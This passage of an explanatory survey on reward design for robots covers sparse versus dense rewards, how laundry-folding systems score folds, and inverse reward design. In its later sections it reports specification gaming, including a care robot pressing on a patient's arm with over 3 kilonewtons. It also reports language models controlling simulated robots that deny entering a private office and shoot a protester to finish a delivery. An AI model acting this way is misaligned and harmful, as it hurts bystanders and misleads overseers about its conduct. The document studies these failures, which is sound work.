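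Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, saw both ends of this range in a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. After training to imitate correct solutions, the model solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles, in which paths of different colours must join matching dots without crossing. They then trained it for 1,000 steps, using groups of 16 and a reward of 1 for a correct video and 0 otherwise. The success rate rose to 72.9% on mazes, but on FlowFree it stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% and ended at 2.5%.

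In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used dense rewards. The FlowFree reward combined four measures: how valid the paths were, whether the original dots were still there, whether each colour formed a connected region, and how much of the grid the paths filled. Zhu and colleagues had to choose a weight for each measure, and set them at 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20. FlowFree success rose to 7.9%, while maze success reached 72.2%, about the same as with the binary reward. The dense rewards also left room for specification gaming, because without a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, the model could produce implausible pictures that satisfied parts of the check.

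The formula assumes that all puzzles are equally hard, and any variation in difficulty lowers the share of informative groups. At a success rate of 2.4%, 32% of FlowFree groups should have been informative under this assumption, which seems like enough to learn something. But if the model always solved 2.4% of the puzzles and never solved the rest, its average success rate would be the same and no group would be informative.

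The effect can be very large. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. The binary reward was 1 if a document with the answer appeared near the top of the results. Only 6.5% of groups of eight rewrites included both successes and failures. The model failed on every rewrite in 18.34% of groups, so if both figures describe the same groups, it must have succeeded on every rewrite in about 75%. If all questions had been equally hard, with a success rate of 80%, the formula would have predicted both successes and failures in 83% of groups.

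Most of the uninformative groups in this study therefore came from questions that were too easy. Harder questions might have helped as much as a denser reward.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether more signal leads to better results. They measured how often a document with the answer appeared in the top three.

| Training | Groups with any signal | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None, original question | not applicable | 71.91% |
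| Binary reward | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Dense reward from search results | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Same, plus a rubric from experts | 44.6% | 74.00% |

A dense reward can keep training going without improving the results. The dense reward from search results gave the model more than six times as many informative groups, but the rewritten questions did no better than the originals. Only the rubric, which Bansal and colleagues built from expert judgments of about 100 rewrites, produced an improvement.

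### Pretrained robots

Many robots now start with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. These models learn from human demonstrations, sometimes tens of thousands of hours' worth. In *RL Token* (2026), a robot starts with such a model and improves using only one reward, a supervisor's verdict of success or failure at the end of each attempt.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of binary reward with rewards for progress on a real two-armed robot. The paper's own progress reward needs one successful demonstration of the task. A model trained on ordinary videos estimates how far the robot has got by comparing the robot's last few camera frames with every part of the demonstration. The robot receives 1 whenever this estimate passes its previous highest value and the match is confident, and 0 otherwise. The paper also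 tested a progress reward from an existing model, RoboMeter.

The table shows successes out of 30 test attempts. Cells with three numbers show the results after 30, 60 and 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Binary reward | RARM | RoboMeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 16, 19, 23 | 19, 23, 29 | 17, 18, 20 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 9, 15, 20 | 17, 21, 25 | 13, 17, 20 |
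| Handing an object over | 2 | 5, 12, 14 | 14, 22, 23 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 2, 3, 7 | 4, 12, 25 | 4, 9, 9 |

The robot learned a good deal from the binary reward on the first three tasks. In drawer opening, its successes rose from 10 to 23, which is not far behind RARM's 29 given only 30 test attempts. Clothes folding has three stages, and the robot almost never completed all of them by chance. On that task, it succeeded 7 times with the binary reward and 25 times with RARM.

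The starting success rate does not fully explain how well the binary reward worked. The robot began with 2 successes out of 30 on both handing over and folding, yet the binary reward worked much better for handing over than for folding. However, two successes in 30 are too few to show that the true starting rates were equal.

RoboMeter's progress reward did worse than the binary reward on the hand-over at every stage. Yang and colleagues blame unreliable estimates of progress. They compared how much reward several progress models would give to one successful and one failed attempt at folding. With RARM, the failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one. With RoboMeter, it earned 88% as much. When they removed RARM's confidence filter, the failed attempt earned nearly twice as much as the successful one. These progress rewards are also not potential-based, because a robot that fails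 keeps the reward it earned along the way.

A designer can also have a program derive the dense reward from the success signal. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* trains a program to tell successful attempts from failed ones and rewards the robot for reaching situations that occur in the successful ones. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the robots learned faster than with the end reward alone on simulated and real tasks. In *BEE*, the designers used an end reward for three tasks, but for aligning a cloth they rewarded each improvement in how well the cloth matched its target region in the camera image.

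A binary reward also gives little information about attempts that already succeed, as the 99% success row in the table of group sizes suggests. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports that a binary reward did not reliably train a pretrained robot model in simulation. A reward that also distinguished efficient successes from narrow ones trained it faster and to a higher success rate on every task. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes a method that keeps one success-or-failure label per attempt but derives two signals from it, one for staying on course to succeed and one for speed, which counts only once success is likely. On three real-world two-armed tasks, success rates rose from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%.

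### What a better start is worth

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares sparse and dense rewards on open models from the Qwen family with different starting points. The models that started well did not need a dense reward. Qwen2-7B learned the target behaviour more than 98% of the time under either reward, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B reached 100% under both. The original Qwen3-8B, which started worst, learned nothing under either. The reward made a large difference only for the small Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 10.0% with the sparse reward and 48.8% with the dense one.

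In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report similar experiments on mathematics and programming. When checked examples are scarce, they recommend using them to train the strongest available model with a sparse reward, because a stronger model can find better solutions by itself. That model then teaches a smaller one with feedback on every word or part of a word. The small model did better this way than when it was trained directly on the sparse reward.

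The same reasoning applies to the table-setting robot and its sixteen-step task. If the robot makes the right choice 70% of the time at each step, it finishes 0.3% of its attempts, and fewer than 3% of groups of eight contain a success. If better demonstrations raise the figure to 90% per step, it finishes 18.5% of its attempts, and about 80% of the groups contain a success to learn from. Demonstrations and pretraining therefore make an end reward much more practical, and small gains at each step matter more as the chore gets longer.

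Demonstrations also move some of the designer's work elsewhere, because people have to record them. The block-stacking researchers threw away more than half of theirs, mostly because the tower fell when the demonstrator let go of a block. So far, demonstrations have helped only partly with chores of realistic length. Even with demonstrations of every chore, the winning policy in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed only 12.4% of its attempts. If all the chores had been equally hard, 65% of groups of eight attempts would have been informative at that rate. But the policy failed every attempt at some chores, and an end reward would still have taught it nothing on those.

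## How laundry-folding systems score a fold

A folded shirt is harder to check than a set table because cloth has no fixed shape that a program could compare with a mark. Several groups have trained robots to fold laundry, and they differ in what they count as a good fold, who or what checks it, and which rewards they add for the earlier steps.

### A fold as a set of distances

The LeHome Challenge 2026, a contest at the robotics conference ICRA, scored folds by geometry. In its online round, two simulated robot arms had to fold one garment lying flat on a table: a long-sleeved top, a short-sleeved top, long trousers or shorts. Each garment has keypoints, fixed points on the cloth such as the ends of the sleeves. Some pairs of keypoints must end up within a set distance of each other, and other pairs must stay at least a set distance apart. A top has to meet five of these conditions and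 trousers four. The minimum distances rule out a shirt squashed into a ball, which would bring all the points close together.

For each condition, the program divides the distance between two points by a threshold to get a ratio d. Points that should meet need a d of at most 1, and points that should stay apart need a d of at least 1. Suppose the ends of two sleeves must come within 5 cm. At 4 cm, d is 0.8 and the condition holds. At 5.1 cm, d is 1.02 and the whole fold fails, because the online round gave no partial credit.

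The organisers tested each entry ten times on each of 80 garments. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the entry that came first of 62. It passed 637 of the 800 attempts, or 79.63%, and the runner-up passed 73.50%. Its pass rate was highest on shorts, at 93.5%, and lowest on short-sleeved tops, at 70.0%. Larchenko also won the contest that scored 14 metrics per attempt, so the same designer has worked with both a very detailed score and a simple pass-or-fail result.

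Larchenko criticized the pass mark as a training reward because it gives almost no signal for correct moves early in an attempt and because "an easy success looks identical to a hard one". A fold earns 1 whether all five distances are well inside their thresholds or only just inside them.

### Credit that the robot can lose

To give the robot earlier feedback, Larchenko reused the contest's own conditions as checkpoints. For tops and long trousers, reaching a checkpoint partway through the fold earns 0.5, and finishing the fold brings the total to 1. Shorts were easy enough to need no checkpoint. For tops, the first 0.5 arrives gradually, as the most important distance shrinks:

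credit so far = 0.5 × (d₀ − m) / (d₀ − d₁)

Here d₀ is the ratio at the start, d₁ is the ratio when the robot reaches the checkpoint, and m is the smallest ratio so far. If d₀ is 5, d₁ is 1 and m is 2.6, the robot has closed 60% of the gap and earned 0.3. Moving the sleeve away and back earns nothing more, because m changes only when the ratio reaches a new low. With the bonus for lifting plates, by contrast, a robot could collect credit in a loop.

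If the fold fails, the robot loses all the credit it has earned. Larchenko removes the credit because a shirt can meet a checkpoint's conditions while the rest of it is hopelessly tangled. The program spreads the loss evenly over the frames after the credit peaked, to avoid one sharp penalty at the end. In an attempt of 600 frames that reaches the checkpoint at frame 200 and gets no further, the robot loses about 0.00125 in each of the remaining 399 frames. The total is always 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the checkpoints cannot make a failed fold score higher than a good one. In potential-based shaping, resetting the potential to zero at the end serves the same purpose.

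Training needs one more number for each moment, the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. The robot's own network supplies the expectation by predicting, from the camera images, the probability that the attempt will succeed. But a standard calculation with this prediction cancels the checkpoint credit completely and leaves only the change in the predicted probability. A perfect predictor would make the checkpoints redundant, so cancelling them would do no harm. Larchenko's predictor was imperfect, so the system used half of each signal:

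signal = 0.5 × new credit + 0.5 × change in predicted probability

If the robot earns 0.5 at a checkpoint while its predicted chance of success rises from 60% to 70%, the standard calculation gives a signal of 0.1. The mixture gives each part half the weight, for a signal of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Larchenko chose equal weights by judgment and later estimated that the best weight for the prediction was between roughly 0.4 and 0.8.

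The predictor was particularly unreliable near the end of a fold. An attempt stops as soon as the fold passes, but a near miss can stay on the table for many frames. Most frames that looked almost done therefore came from failures, and the predicted probability of success dropped just before real successes. Larchenko describes the almost-done frames from successes and failures as visually identical. He corrected the imbalance by giving the last 20 frames of each success 20 times the weight.

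Larchenko ranked the successes on each garment by their worst margin, which is the margin on the condition that came closest to failing. The best 20% received an advantage bonus of 0.3. The training program picks frames with a probability proportional to e raised to the advantage, so the bonus makes these frames about 35% more likely to be picked, unless their advantage has already reached its cap. The bonus rewards neatness beyond what a fold needs to pass. It may also have raised the pass rate, since many of the remaining failures looked almost correct and had one distance just outside its threshold. The simulator also has a score for the "niceness" of the final fold, but Larchenko did not use it.

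The win shows that this combination works, but not which parts matter. Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study and ran few ablations (tests that remove one part at a time). The system also began by imitating scripted demonstrations, and its final training pool included about 12,500 of its own attempts.

### Faults written down one at a time

The rewards in *ALOE* rely on a person instead of a geometric test. The robot takes a T-shirt from a basket, flattens it and folds it. It receives 0 if the shirt is "neatly folded" and −1 for every step before that. It also receives a fixed penalty if it does any of the following:

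- closes its gripper on nothing, or on several layers of cloth
- shakes the shirt repeatedly
- starts folding before it has flattened the shirt
- flattens the shirt again in the middle of folding
- hits the table
- takes more than 10,000 steps

Apart from the time limit, these are intermediate preferences that the designers wrote down one at a time. Each would normally need a definition, a sensor and a weight. Here a person watching the robot replaces the sensor, and can end an attempt when something goes wrong and take over the arms to finish the fold. The definitions can also stay short because the person can decide on the spot how many shakes count as "repeatedly", whereas a program would need an exact number.

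The designers avoided choosing separate weights by giving every fault the same penalty, equal to the average length of an attempt at the task. An empty grasp therefore carries the same penalty as a collision with the table.

Hitting the table is the only fault on the list that clearly concerns damage. Grabbing several layers or folding too early matters mostly because it tends to spoil the result, so these entries are closer to guesses about method, which Sutton and Barto advise designers to leave out. One of these guesses could even make the result less neat, because a robot that smooths out a wrinkle halfway through gets the same penalty as one that hits the table. The list omits stretching the fabric and dragging it over a dirty surface.

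Even a single penalty takes some care to design. Suppose each step scores −1, the average attempt lasts 3,000 steps, and a fault adds a penalty of −3,000 to match. Without discounting, a robot that commits a fault at step 100 scores −100 − 3,000 = −3,100, which is better than the −4,000 it would score for folding the shirt successfully in 4,000 steps. *ALOE* uses γ = 0.99, which makes the success score higher, at about −100 compared with about −1,161 for the fault.

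But γ = 0.99 also shrinks distant rewards and penalties to almost nothing, as it would for the T-shirt that takes 10,000 commands. A penalty of 3,000 that is 800 steps away (about 27 seconds at 30 commands a second) counts about as much as one extra step. The fault list therefore acts partly as a dense reward, because it gives the robot feedback during the early flattening, when the reward for a finished shirt is too distant to matter.

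The trained robot folded the shirt in 58.7% of 60 trials. Two other learning methods reached 52.2% and 43.0%, and imitation alone reached 15.0%. With 60 trials the standard error is about six percentage points, so the gap between the best two is weak evidence that the first is better. The comparisons are also between learning methods, and none isolates the effect of the fault list.

### Progress estimated from video

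A scoring system can estimate how far along the robot is at each moment instead of listing faults. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this from video of people folding T-shirts with remote-controlled robot arms.

The simplest way to label such a video is by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through gets 0.5. But some people take much longer than others to flatten a shirt, so the same flat shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues divided the task into stages instead and gave each one its average share of the total time.

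| Stage | Average share of the time | Progress at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A newly flattened shirt now always gets a progress score of 0.35, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the score rises linearly with time, so a frame halfway through flattening gets 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225.

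Annotators marked where each stage began and ended in 500 demonstrations with these five stages and in another 200 with eight stages, which split the folding into separate moves. That came to about 4,100 stages for one chore. The annotators also flagged serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, and Chen and colleagues left out demonstrations with these mistakes when they trained the progress model. They could therefore build in a preference about how to do the task by choosing the data, without having to give that preference a weight.

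Chen and colleagues tested the model on demonstrations it had not seen and on 36 attempts by a real robot. On the demonstrations, its mean squared error was 0.009, or a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rival, ReWiND, had a mean squared error of 0.019, or a typical error of about 0.14. The robot attempts were split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The model sorted 35 of them correctly, and ReWiND sorted 27.

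The rule counted an attempt as a success if its final estimate and its average over the last third of the attempt were both high. It then split the remaining attempts at their median, which suited a test with equal numbers of partial successes and failures. This made the sorting a little easier than judging unknown attempts one at a time.

Accuracy on human demonstrations is a poor guide to accuracy on robots, because people rarely undo their progress. During training, Chen and colleagues added some frames in reverse order to show the model progress being lost. A version trained without these reversed frames did slightly better on the demonstrations but sorted only 30 of the 36 robot attempts correctly, because it scored failures too highly. In one attempt, the robot nearly finished folding a shirt, crumpled it, and then put it in the corner unfolded. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high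 score. A robot trained on that score could be rewarded for putting crumpled shirts in the right place.

Chen and colleagues mainly used the progress estimates to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should imitate. Parts where progress went backwards got no weight. Parts at a pace that would finish the whole task in about 90 seconds got full weight, and slower parts got partial weight. The table shows successes out of 12 attempts.

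| Training | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Imitate only demonstrations under 2 minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weight by ReWiND's estimates | 6 | 3 |
| Weight by SARM's estimates | 10 | 8 |

Each cell has only twelve attempts, but the gap between 0 and 8 is large. The weights reward fast progress, so they favour speed, as a per-step penalty does, and do not reflect how gently the robot handles the laundry.

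RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6, estimates progress from a single label per attempt, success or failure, and needs no annotated stages. Amin and colleagues train a separate model, the value function, on these labels. It takes the camera images at a given moment and predicts the return from then on, which is minus the number of steps left if the attempt will succeed.

The advantage of a stretch of actions then follows from two predictions. Suppose the model predicts 4,000 more steps to a finished shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 3,900. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 4,000 − 3,900 − 50 = +50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 4,200, the advantage is 4,000 − 4,200 − 50 = −250. One label at the end of an attempt can therefore produce feedback on thousands of actions.

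Amin and colleagues turn each advantage into a yes-or-no marker and feed it to the policy as an extra input during training. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and receives the marker for good actions when deployed. Human operators may also step in to correct the robot, and these corrections become training data. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π*0.6, reports that the robot folded 50 different items without interruption in a home that was new to it. This is good evidence of endurance, but it doesn't show how neat the folds were.

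The value function measures progress by time, so it favours the quickest route to a fold the person will accept. Amin and colleagues note that reward signals in the real world "might be ambiguous or stochastic", so the same fold could pass one day and fail another. If the person accepts sloppy folds, a robot that trains well will learn to make them.

### Whether "neatly folded" is an easy check

A towel is the easiest laundry to judge because it is a rectangle. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results from trials of its humanoid robot in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the grading rules, which Figure fixed before the trials. The robot had three minutes to fold each towel, and the four corners had to lie within an inch of each other. When it made a bed, the pillows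 and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, and the fabric had to be smooth. It also had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each.

An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety, so the rules did cover one aspect of how the robot worked. The corner rule sets a numerical standard for neatness only at the corners, so a towel with a deep crease across the middle could still meet it.

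Market Business News reports that the robot completed 56% of its attempts, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. Levi's article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the count as 237 of 420 attempts. These results combine towels, beds and toys, so they do not show how often the robot folded towels correctly.

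Small failure rates compound here as they do in the sixteen-step table task, so a robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would clear the room in about 56% of attempts. This matters less for Figure than it would for a designer who trained on the pass mark, because Figure used the rules to grade the trials and trained on the recordings and on examples of the three chores from other places.

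The LeHome organisers changed their scoring when the contest moved from the simulator to real garments. At the final in Vienna in June 2026, a jury gave the best teams from the online round points for partial success, such as folding a single sleeve, and for the quality of each step. Unseen garments earned a 50% bonus. Larchenko came second with 865 points out of a possible 1,080. The winner, with 895, had been sixth online. The robot and the garments had also changed, so we can't tell how much the new scoring affected the order.

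Larchenko's training method changed even more than the scoring. Larchenko had won the online round with a reward made from keypoint distances. Those distances came from the simulator, so Larchenko could not use the reward on a physical shirt, at least not in the week or so available. Larchenko went back to imitation and used human interventions as a rough substitute for the reward. The policy trained most often on frames in which a person was correcting the robot, and the weight given to its own actions fell towards zero over the five seconds before the person took over.

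| System | What counts as a good fold | Who or what checks | What the designers added for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeHome, online round | Four or five distances | Simulator | Checkpoint credit, lost on failure (Larchenko's addition) |
| LeHome, final | Full and partial folds, quality of each step | Jury | Points for parts of the fold |
| *ALOE* | "Neatly folded" | Person watching the robot | −1 per step and a penalty for listed faults |
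| Chen and colleagues | "Neatly folded", in the corner, within 3 or 5 minutes | Experimenters | Progress through annotated stages |
| Amin and colleagues | Success label for each attempt | People | Estimated return from each moment |
| Figure | Corners within an inch, 3 minutes per towel | Graders who did not know which version they were judging | Nothing, as the rules served only as a test |

Neither *ALOE* nor *SARM* gives a measurement for "neatly folded". A person can look at a shirt and decide whether the phrase applies, but that does not make it easy to define. Neither paper reports how often two people would agree about the same shirt, and a reward that changes with the judge gives the robot an inconsistent target.

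Neatness is also a matter of degree, so any pass mark will separate some folds that are nearly alike. A company that folds laundry for customers in homes and laundromats notes on the website of its partner, Physical Intelligence, that even a slightly misplaced corner can affect the quality of a fold. A customer may notice a difference between two folds that a yes-or-no label treats as the same. The company tracks fold quality, the time per article and how many times its remote specialists have to step in.

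Even a precise scoring rule can depend on how people classify the garment. One pair of real long trousers looked like shorts even to Larchenko, but the contest required the fold for long trousers. In one of two attempts, the robot treated them as shorts and stopped early. Larchenko attributes this more to an ambiguous label than to a real failure.

Checking the result still takes much less work than checking how the robot folded the garment. A person can judge a finished shirt in a few seconds, though the attempt may have lasted several minutes. Applying the fault list in *ALOE* means watching the whole attempt, and the annotators for *SARM* had to mark the stages of 700 demonstrations before the model could estimate progress on one kind of garment.

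## What an end-state check misses, and attempts to fill the gap

In late 2026, researchers who examined whole attempts instead of final scores found that some robots earned high scores in ways few people would accept. Other researchers have worked for about a decade on how a robot could infer people's unstated preferences.

### High scores for strange or painful behaviour

The largest of these studies is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of Edinburgh. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model takes over the designer's trial and error. The language model reads a description of a task and writes several reward functions as code. A simulated robot trains on each one, the system scores the results, and the language model revises the best reward. In one round for a button-pressing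 task, the best of eight rewards trained a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst trained one that never succeeded.

The makers of each simulated task also wrote a reference reward, which the language model never sees. To find out whether a high score meant that the robot had behaved as intended, two of the researchers watched clips of the trained policies and rated each for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

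| Comparison | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Raters with the benchmark scores, all tasks | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Same, robot arm on a tabletop | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Same, care of a patient | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Same, humanoid robot | 0.26 | not meaningful |

The raters agreed more about whether the robot had done the task than about whether it had done it naturally. This fits the claim that people find results easier to judge than manner, but there were only two raters, both authors of the study, and they may have shared expectations that two strangers would not.

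The raters also agreed completely in some cases. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were 0, the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. The table has no figure for these tasks because a correlation needs some variation. The raters were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the tabletop arm and 47% for the patient-care robot. People may find it easier to agree that a gait is absurd than that an arm moved a little too abruptly.

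The researchers looked at 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed as they moved, and raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training process caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the weakness is in the reward.

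These reference rewards are dense, yet feedback at every step did not prevent unwanted behaviour. An end-state check that tested whether the robot had crossed the room would fail the robot that rocks in place but still pass the one that hops backwards.

The most worrying example is a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a patient's arm. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The robot scored poorly on the simulator's separate reward for human preferences, so its designers had already written a measure that detected the problem, but the score the robot did well on did not include it.

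The researchers also built two systems from a few simple design choices, and these ranked first and second among the systems they compared. Better search raised the scores, but none of the systems, old or new, reliably produced policies that both succeeded and looked natural on the care and humanoid tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as language models get better at earning high scores, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

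Adding naturalness to the reward would create a new problem, because a naturalness rating would penalize both harmful behavior and behavior that merely differs from the method the designer expected. Pressing on a patient with 3 kilonewtons is wrong whatever the rater expected, while hopping backwards is only strange and might be acceptable in a factory. The robot that learned to advance a nut by tapping it would probably be rated lower too, although its designers were pleased with the method.

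### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots directly, and tests of them give more examples of what a completion score hides. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

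Most of the success conditions describe a final state. A dish must rest in the dishwasher rack with the robot's hands away, and every piece of laundry must be in the drum. Some also limit mess. When the robot makes pour-over coffee, at least 150 ml of water must pass through the dripper and at most 5% may spill. When it waters plants, each pot must get at least 60 ml and up to 20% may spill. In the navigation tests, every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt without moving a package.

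With these limits, the designer has to decide only how much spilling is too much, whereas a penalty would also require deciding how many seconds a spilled millilitre is worth. Setting a limit still takes judgment, as the fourfold difference between coffee and plants suggests. A limit works well for water because spilled water can be measured afterwards.

The success condition for the dishwasher task does not mention damage, so Artificial Analysis ran a separate experiment with a breakable dish. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the firm told the models the dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had been told about the preference but lacked the skill to act on it, which is a different problem from an incomplete reward and needs a different solution. In the main test, only five dishes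 reached the rack in 90 attempts. The models were weak at grasping in general. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it, which looks odd but gets the box there safely.

Other tests looked at conduct. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures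 and warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates.

A check on whether an object reached a person would pass the delivery of the knife, unless the designer had thought to include the person's age. Walking through a private office leaves no trace in the final state, and neither does swinging a knife past a guest's face. A designer without a sensor for such behavior might ask the robot what it did, but these runs suggest that the answer can be false.

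*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a third test, in which models controlled a simulated delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. Three of the five models never shot anyone.

None of these three groups trained a model on a sparse reward, so their results do not show that sparse rewards cause this kind of behaviour. Bhamidipaty's group attributes the failures mostly to poor understanding of the scene. The results still matter for reward design because, if a designer trained one of these models further and rewarded only completed deliveries, training would reinforce a delivery with a shooting as strongly as one without.

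### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that it should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well in tests on lawns and paths, but it doesn't account for lava, so the robot drives straight through lava when it encounters some. Researchers call this a negative side effect, a harmful change that the robot causes because the reward leaves something out.

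The robot can avoid this if it knows where the engineer did her testing. It considers many candidates for the reward she truly has in mind. For each candidate, it works out how well her written reward would have served her in the test setting. The method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test setting. The number β stands for the designer's skill. If β is high, she almost always writes a reward that serves her well, and if it is 0, she writes one at random. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate.

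The test setting had no lava, so V is the same whether the designer hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The written reward is therefore no evidence of her preference, and the robot stays uncertain about it.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points per square. A short cut across three lava squares saves four steps, each worth 1 point, so compared with going round it gains −26, +4 or +34. The average is +4, so a robot that maximised the average would take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which steers away from places where the candidate values differ. A robot that compared the worst cases, −26 against 0, would go round.

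They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid with grass, dirt, targets and, only in the test maps, lava. A robot that took the written reward literally went through the lava, and a robot that used the inference avoided it. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on some squares, where one indicated grass and the other a target. The literal robot headed for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector.

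The same reasoning applies to the table-setting robot and shows the method's limits. Suppose the designer tested the robot only on a steel table that plates cannot scratch, and it then moves to a home with a wooden table. The end reward would have satisfied the designer in testing whether or not they cared about scratches, so the robot stays unsure whether scratches matter and lifts the plates to be safe.

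Suppose the test table was wooden and the designer didn't notice the scratches. The designer could have used only the reward of −1 per step, which leads to the hurried 57-step run, or added a penalty for scratches, which leads to the careful 60-step run. The last column gives the chance that each kind of designer would omit the penalty, with β = 0.5.

| What the designer truly wants | Value of the hurried run | Value of the careful run | Chance of leaving the penalty out |
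|---|---|---|---|
| A scratch costs 10 | −67 | −60 | 3% |
| A scratch costs nothing | −57 | −60 | 82% |

If the robot began with even odds, the missing penalty would lower the probability that the designer cares about scratches from 50% to about 3%. The robot would treat an oversight as indifference whenever the damage was visible during testing. With a lower β of 0.1, the probability would fall only to 37%. The mistakes experts made in Booth and colleagues' study are a reason to set β low, but a low β also weakens everything else the robot could learn from the written reward.

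The probability is also hard to calculate exactly, because the robot would have to work out the best behaviour under every reward that the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. One of them treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the test setting. β sets the number of demonstrations, so a robot that trusts its designer more behaves as if it had seen more of them.

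### Evidence from an unbroken vase

A home also contains evidence about its owner's preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, an owner asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Because the vase is still intact after the owner has been walking around the room for some time, the robot can infer that the owner has been avoiding it.

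The strength of this evidence depends on how often the owner could have broken the vase. Suppose there are four equally short routes across the room and one of them goes over the vase. An owner who didn't care about the vase would pick a route at random. After one crossing, the vase would be intact 75% of the time, so the robot learns little from finding it whole. After 20 crossings, it would be intact only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An intact vase is then about 300 times as likely if the owner avoids it as if the owner doesn't care.

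The algorithm does this calculation for many things at once. For each candidate set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have led to the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past trajectory | θ).

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. Carpets get a weight near zero because walking on a carpet leaves no mark. Finally, the algorithm adds the inferred preferences to the stated task:

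final reward = inferred preferences + λ × stated task reward.

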